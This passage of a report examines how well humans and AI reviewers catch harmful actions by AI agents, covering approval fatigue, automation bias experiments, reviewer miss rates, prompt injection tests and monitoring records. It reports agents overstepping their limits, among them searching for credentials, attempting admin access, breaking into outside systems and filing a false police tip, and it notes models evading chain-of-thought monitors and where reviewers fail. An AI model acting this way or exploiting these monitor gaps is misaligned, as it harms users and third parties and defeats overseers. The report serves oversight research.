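Others expect the problem to fade as people get used to agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These are reasons to think adapting may be hard, but only studies that follow reviewers over time could settle whether people manage it.

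Volume is a more serious problem for redesign. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Even a perfect reviewer who sees one action in 10,000 can do almost nothing about the rest. In READY's formula, raising that reviewer's success rate from 50% to 100% would improve the whole system's reliability by only 0.005 percentage points.

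But that calculation counts every action equally, and the few that reach a person may be the most dangerous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring how well human reviewers detect problems, because AI monitors don't cover everything and sometimes fail. It warns that companies may hand more review to AI while their staff become less able to take over. It also notes that a surge of flagged actions could greatly lengthen the time people need to review and fix problems.

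Reid and colleagues would handle a surge by slowing the agents down. A company can do that with agents that write code overnight, though it loses some output, but a bank can't hold millions of card payments while its staff catch up. In work like this, people can set the rules, examine samples and handle disputed cases, but software has to make most of the individual decisions. Even with the best-designed human review, the bank would depend on an automated system to choose which cases people see.

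## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

However an organisation chooses cases for human review, the reviewer still has to notice what is wrong with them. Decades before coding agents existed, psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably, and most of the experiments published in 2026 support them. But results vary widely by task. In one experiment, 1 in 12 participants fixed a bug in one program, and 9 in 12 fixed a bug in another.

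### Why checking a reliable machine is difficult

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants and flight decks, where an automatic system runs the process and an operator takes over if it fails. Bainbridge thought no one could do the monitoring this job requires. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

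When a machine does a job better than its operator, even an attentive operator can't repeat its work in real time to check it, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because someone whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions may not be able to tell which ones to accept.

Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. A programmer who comes back from lunch to an approval prompt has had no such preparation.

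The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, so it does not carry over directly to coding agents, whose users may see dozens of prompts in half an hour. In both jobs, though, nearly everything the reviewer sees is fine.

Later research on automation bias distinguished two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the machine's wrong advice. A programmer makes an omission error by overlooking a bug because the automatic tests passed, and a commission error by approving a harmful command because an AI agent proposed it.

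According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Someone supervising several dependable AI agents late in the evening meets all three conditions.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still often miss them. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced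 readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Few hospitals would keep using a system that was wrong that often. A more reliable system would make fewer errors, but Bainbridge's argument implies that radiologists would be less prepared for them.

### Anthropic's planted commands

The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They refused 13.6% of the planted commands, while Anthropic's AI reviewer refused 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the reviewer allowed. With this many testers, chance could plausibly have shifted the human result by only about two percentage points in either direction. How well the result applies to ordinary users is much less certain.

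The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start, and that habit, rather than fatigue, would explain some of the decline.

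The testers were also working on a project that was not their own, so a deletion would not have hurt them. People protecting their own database have more reason to read a command, and know better what it would do. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would alone. Anthropic's announcement gives no examples of the commands either, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger was.

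A larger limitation is that the study compared auto mode with habitual clicking, not careful review, because it did not warn any group of testers to look for dangerous commands. The result is relevant to Anthropic's choice of a default setting, since most people who use a default will answer prompts as they usually do. It provides little evidence about how well an engineer would check a planned change to a live database.

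Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users were working on their own projects, so this partly addresses the objection about the test environment. But they had chosen their own mode, and some may have approved actions by hand because their work was riskier.

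Willison accepted Anthropic's argument against requiring constant human approval. He thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, though he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

### When people know that threats are coming

People do much better when they expect danger. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game's author analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them.

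That is almost five times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the gap can't all be due to the warning, because the two groups saw different commands and many of the players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Suspicion was also much less disruptive in the game than it would be at work, where a user who expected every third command to be an attack would get very little done.

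The type of threat mattered a great deal:

| Type of command | Example | Share that players missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a malicious package with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

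Players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script a project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". The game's history log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside address. Players missed 52.5% of the threats hidden behind familiar script names like this one, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to send data out or run outside code. So even people who had been looking for attacks throughout the game often judged the command without checking what it would do.

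Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which a programmer can easily regenerate, and 59% of requests to change a setting to the company's own package server. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A warning makes people more suspicious, and they catch some of the additional threats only because they refuse more commands of every kind, including safe ones.

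### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users became less careful or the agent proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Approval rates don't measure how often users catch dangerous commands. Suppose two users each review 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous, and each refuses 300. The first user's refusals include all 10 dangerous commands, and the second user's include none. Both users have an approval rate of 97%.

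The 39% rejection rate for plans is a little more informative, because it shows that many people don't automatically approve everything an agent proposes. But users lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent has not yet done the work, and they may do it only because reading the plan made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing.

People who engage closely with an agent's proposals may still adopt its preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with a coding agent. The specialists had to estimate the benefits of an advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Four questions of method, such as how to measure productivity, each had two defensible answers.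 A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly pointed to the other answer.

The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured one recommendation over the other, the specialists' choice shifted by 17 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

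Neither option was wrong, so the specialists did not miss an error. The result matters for the argument that people should keep the authority to make judgement calls, because an organisation that thought its experts were choosing the method would mostly have been getting the agent's choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the safeguard against fitting the analysis to the results. But an effect this large is unlikely to depend on a late change of plan.

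### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested reviewers who had some relevant skill. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it deteriorate. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign that something had gone badly wrong.

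The study tested cognitive forcing by having half of the participants classify the recording before they saw the AI's answer. They could then change their own answer. The other half saw the AI's answer before giving theirs.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%, and a participant who realised that the AI was always wrong on these recordings could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

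Cognitive forcing did not help. The two groups did about equally well overall, but on the last ten recordings those who had answered first did worse, at 52% against 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite, though with 24 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

One possible explanation, which Schlicker and colleagues offer tentatively, is that the advertised 96% accuracy made participants doubt themselves instead of the system. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer, the accuracy of those first answers held steady throughout the experiment, but participants' confidence in them declined, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI did.

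Few participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust ratings had fallen by only about a tenth, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how experienced heart specialists would do. Schlicker and colleagues call all the participants physicians, but 37.5% were medical students in their final year and another 39.6% were doctors still in supervised training. Only 11 were experienced doctors, from several specialties. Experience made no difference to the results, but 11 people are too few to rule out an effect. The participants also had only a recording and a few details about each patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient or order another test. Real malfunctions may be harder to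 notice than this one, because they can be subtle or come and go.

### Silent and visible defects

Unlike someone listening to a heart recording, programmers can run the code and see what happens. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious bug that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a "silent" bug that the checks did not catch.

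Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since the software reported what went wrong and they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent bugs (39%), even though they had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

| Task | Silent bug in the agent's code | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Joined back-to-back classes that should stay separate | 1 of 12 |
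| Build attendance lists | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report the status of equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first-listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

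An average catch rate hides differences this large. Almost anyone can see that a refund should reduce a bill, but it is less obvious that a program might treat two classes as overlapping when one ends just as the next begins. The 39% figure therefore depends partly on which six bugs the researchers chose.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a bug, they had gone beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of those 65, none of the extra checks were specific to the task. For instance, participants reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. They could have exposed the billing bug by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total was zero. Participants produced evidence of the bug in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

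Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where a bug remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the bug, so the figures don't show that taking longer would have helped.

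Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of silent bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The people who gain most from having an agent write code may therefore be the least able to check it.

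Catch rates rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, which participants began after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Their later checks were more often relevant to the task, and they understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but one participant told the researchers that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them check more thoroughly in the second.

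This alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a single success may be enough to make people relax, which would be a serious problem for anyone supervising an agent that succeeds hundreds of times in a row.

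The tasks were short and the code was not going into a real product. One participant said they put in less effort because the stakes seemed low. Professional reviewers would have more reason to be careful, but would also have much more code to read.

### When a person adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before coding agents became common. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in a review loop.

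People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, which is roughly the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, then, an organisation that cared only about performance would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. An experiment that used the same design for different tasks shows both patterns:

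| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species. Most people can't reliably tell a fake review from a real one, so they can't tell when the AI has misjudged one.

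The overall loss also appears in newer research, although the earlier findings could have become outdated as AI improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the earlier analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published results in *AutoAnalysis* from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. That 0.35 loss comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself, and leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced it to 0.20.

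AI agents did nearly all the work of *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it are probably weaker than current ones. If the earlier pattern continues, people will find it harder to improve on the accuracy of stronger systems. In the new data, AI alone already did significantly better than people alone on tasks that involved choosing between options.

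Human review has worked fairly well in some of these settings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of clinicians who were shown automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The clinicians rejected the wrong reading about three times out of four. They accepted it in the other quarter of cases, which harmed some patients, who received drugs they did not need. Players of the approval game caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, and nine of twelve programmers fixed the billing bug.

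In each of these cases, the reviewers knew enough to judge the answer without relying on the machine's account of it. A clinician can read a heart trace, and a programmer knows what a refund is. The failures mostly involve something the reviewer could not see or did not think to check, such as the contents of a script.

Participants in the heart-sound experiment knew enough to classify some recordings correctly, but they abandoned correct answers to follow a failing AI. Once the AI began to deteriorate, participants' unaided answers were more accurate than their answers with its help. Those who classified each recording before getting the AI's help therefore produced useful evidence about its errors, but lost some of it when they revised their answers.

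Other research suggests that people contribute more when they work separately from the AI. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, reported in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. The people made their own diagnoses rather than approving an AI's. In *AutoAnalysis*, too, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other differences between the experiments could explain this. A hospital could apply the same idea by keeping its doctors' first answers and comparing them with the AI's. A sudden rise in disagreement would then reveal a malfunction even if no individual doctor had noticed one.

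## What do AI reviewers catch and miss?

In published tests, AI reviewers have missed from under 1% to 17% of harmful actions, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test cases. The reviewers do best on clear-cut attacks written by researchers as tests, and worst on real cases where an agent trying to help did more than its user wanted. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the reviewers and sell the agents.

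### Auto mode's first results

Anthropic published its first measurements of auto mode's reviewer in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To measure false alarms, the company used 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of them, about 40. The rate could be higher elsewhere, because people who work at an AI company may give agents clearer instructions than most customers do.

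Anthropic measured misses on 52 real actions it calls "overeager", meaning that the agent understood the user's goal but went further than the user would have approved. In one incident of this kind, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, started searching the computer for other credentials. Employees had either refused the 52 actions at the time or flagged them later. The AI reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, so the real miss rate is higher if the cases people overlook are harder for a model too.

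Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go, many of them disguised. The reviewer missed 5.7% of these. Sending passwords to an unknown server is almost always wrong, so the reviewer rarely has to interpret what the user wanted. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from agents trying to solve a real user's problem.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer found evidence that looked like consent but did not check whether the consent covered everything the action would affect. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the agent decides to force-push. The reviewer recognises the danger but allows the action because the request seems to cover it. In other cases, the reviewer treated a user's earlier approval of something similar as standing permission. Anthropic tried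 rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Another person reading the same conversation could easily make the same mistake, but the user is much less likely to, because they know what they meant by "clean up". A user who actually reads the prompt therefore has an advantage over any other reviewer on questions of consent, and a more capable model would only partly remove that advantage.

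The actions that the reviewer catches tend to go much further beyond the user's request. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped all three. Anthropic picked these examples to promote the product, so they show that the reviewer can catch such actions but not how often it does.

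### How the base rate changes the picture

Suppose an organisation's agents attempt 100,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful. If Anthropic's March figures hold, the reviewer blocks about 83 of the harmful actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks about 400 harmless actions, 0.4% of the other 99,900. The 100 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Harmful and blocked | Harmful and allowed | Harmless and blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
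|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 360 | 96% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from one row to the next, because most actions are harmless in every row. The number of harmful actions that get through rises in proportion to the number attempted. More than half of blocks are correct once about one action in 200 is harmful.

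When harmful actions are very rare, a user who overrides a block will nearly always be right. Users may then start overriding blocks without reading them, which is how approval prompts lost much of their value. When harmful actions are common, the blocks are reliable but more harmful actions get past the reviewer, and the organisation needs a tighter sandbox or a better-behaved agent more than a better reviewer.

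The base rate also affects whether the reviewer's slower second check is worthwhile. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, the quick check alone would let through about seven of them, compared with 17 when both checks are used. But it would also block almost 8,500 harmless actions instead of 400, or roughly 780 extra false alarms for each extra harmful action stopped. If one action in 100 were harmful, that ratio would fall to about 77. Someone whose agents work on a live database might accept that, since the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. However, auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session, and with the quick check alone, this would happen after about 235 harmless actions.

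False alarms also make block counts hard to interpret. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of just 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing a block. Many agent sessions are longer than that, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure.

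The table also assumes that each action is a separate event. An agent that has settled on a harmful approach may try it more than once. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would get through is 43%. In practice the chance is probably lower, because a reviewer that has recognised the danger once will often recognise it again.

### Later tests of auto mode

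Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find the reviewer's weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, using three sets of cases covering broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo then shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

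Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are more informative because a company can patch the particular cases it has been given. The improvement on them suggests the extra facts help with new attacks too.

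The 7% and the 17% from March come from different kinds of cases, so the lower figure doesn't show that auto mode has improved. Apollo designed its attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. A reviewer that knows a repository is public still doesn't know what the user agreed to, so the most common mistake from March may be as common as before.

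Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved sessions. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But these percentages cover only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged as suspicious, which are probably much more harmful than ordinary sessions.

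The flagging could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when it is not. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 auto mode sessions but only 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% in manual mode. This could happen if the safety systems flagged a session whenever auto mode blocked an action. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

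The comparison could also be unfair to auto mode. Its sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives an agent more opportunities to do harm. Neither percentage includes harm that the safety systems missed. A random sample of all sessions would remove the distortion from flagging. Anthropic would have to assign modes at random to correct for users choosing their own.

### OpenAI's results and an outside test

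OpenAI tested Auto-review largely on synthetic cases, because its own staff's work contains too few dangerous actions to measure a catch rate. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Test cases | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overreach: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | Refusing the action | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injection: running outside code, stealing secrets, uploading data | Refusing the action | 99.3% |
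| The same prompt injection test with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Refusing the action | 90.2% |
| The hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench | Refusing at least one action in the session | 96.1% |

Adding two types of attack to the prompt injection test raised the miss rate from under 1% to almost 10%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these additional cases because it did not consider them serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. If they are right, the test's labels were too strict and the reviewer is better than its 90.2% catch rate suggests. Still, researchers who decide after a test which misses were reasonable can easily be too generous. The MonitoringBench result also uses a lenient standard, because the reviewer may refuse one action in a session without refusing the one that does the damage.

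To measure false alarms, OpenAI tested Auto-review on real requests from March 2026 that its staff had approved by hand. Auto-review refused 0.9% of them, though some of those refusals may have been correct, given how carelessly people approve requests. Anthropic's rate is lower, at 0.4%, but the published figures don't show which company's reviewer is better, because Anthropic's is a share of tool calls in general, while Auto-review handles only requests to leave a sandbox.

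One outside test ran Claude Code and Codex, in the versions available in July 2026, on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs and did not see the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no reviewer or sandbox | Attacks that succeeded with the AI reviewer |
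|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is mostly evidence about the models, which so rarely followed the hidden instructions that auto mode had almost nothing to catch. In Codex, Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the test did not measure how much each contributed.

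None of the 720 attempts against auto mode succeeded, but they are weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be, because they repeated 72 scenarios ten times each. If those scenarios are a fair sample, up to about 4% of similar ones could still work. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, without the protections built into the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had tuned their scenarios on an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the scenarios harder for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

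### What months of monitoring can show

Tests with planted attacks can measure a miss rate, but not how often agents misbehave in normal work. OpenAI's monitor of finished coding sessions was meant to measure that. In five months it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions, and none at the top level from real work. Even if there were only 20 million sessions, that is about one moderate alert per 20,000. The monitor also found incidents that employees had not reported, according to IT Brief Australia.

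This record can't show that the other sessions were harmless, because a session with a missed problem looks the same in the statistics as one with no problem. If the monitor missed a serious problem in one session in 100,000, 20 million sessions would include 200 such cases. A team that read 1,000 unflagged sessions at random would have a 99% chance of finding none of them.

The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this is weak evidence of its reliability if there were few reports. With only five, a monitor that missed a third of such problems would still have a 13% chance of catching them all. With 30, even a monitor that missed a tenth would have only a 4% chance, so a perfect record would be much stronger evidence.

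The absence of top-level alerts is especially hard to interpret because a scheming model would have reason to hide what it was doing. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra and similar models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to in tests, so a clean record with earlier agents may not carry over to newer ones.

### Incidents that took weeks or months to find

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how an AI reviewer can miss something because it never reviews it. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the incidents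 by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have been online.

An AI agent had done the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident in it, dating from January. An AI reviewer can't recognise a break-in from a transcript it never receives, so a catch rate measured only on the transcripts it reads will overstate how much an organisation catches.

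Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Its wide coverage makes it much less likely that another incident of the same kind remains undiscovered. But finding four known incidents is weak evidence of the scan's accuracy, since a scan that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16.

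A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around limits on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

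The sensitive form was a police tip line. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

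The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and then told the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* says this happened on 7 October, while Anthropic says 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A same-day alert would not have stopped the submission, but Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip before a detective or the victim's family acted on it.

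Reviewers built to detect one kind of danger may miss another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, deployed by August, that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might have missed the false tip to the police even if it had been running in July, because the test itself sent the model to live websites. The tip also resembles the consent cases that auto mode gets wrong. The instructions neither allowed nor prohibited using the form, so a reviewer would have had to infer that permission to try out a web page did not extend to giving the police false information.

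After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in its report. Those tests were necessary but easy to pass, because the company already knew the cases. Apollo's retest with unseen attacks was a much better guide to how a reviewer would handle the next incident. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

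### Work without a checkable answer

In most of these tests, experts can eventually agree on whether an action was harmful. AI companies also want models to review work that nobody can check this way, such as research plans. A poorly chosen project can waste months, and its flaws may not become clear until the end.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, mostly in response to questions derived from real ones. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals on each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

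Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence requirement raised that to 68%, and the requirement for a clear gap in scores helped raise it to an estimated 77% on the final set. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are among the strongest at agentic tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models. But these were the pairs on which people found the choice clearest, so models would probably do no better on closer ones.

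TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would lead to good research, so a model that spotted a flaw the experts had overlooked would lose marks for it. A LessWrong commenter also thought the test gave both the experts and the model too little to work with. The commenter estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both models and people might do better with more resources.

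Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, noting that Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

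## Do the reviewers' mistakes overlap?

A company whose AI reviewer misses one harmful action in ten can add a second reviewer and let either block an action. The second reviewer helps only when it blocks a harmful action that the first let through. Its catch rate doesn't show how often that will happen, because both may miss the same actions. An agent and its reviewer can also make the same mistake, if the reviewer shares the misunderstanding that led the agent to act.

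### The joint miss rate

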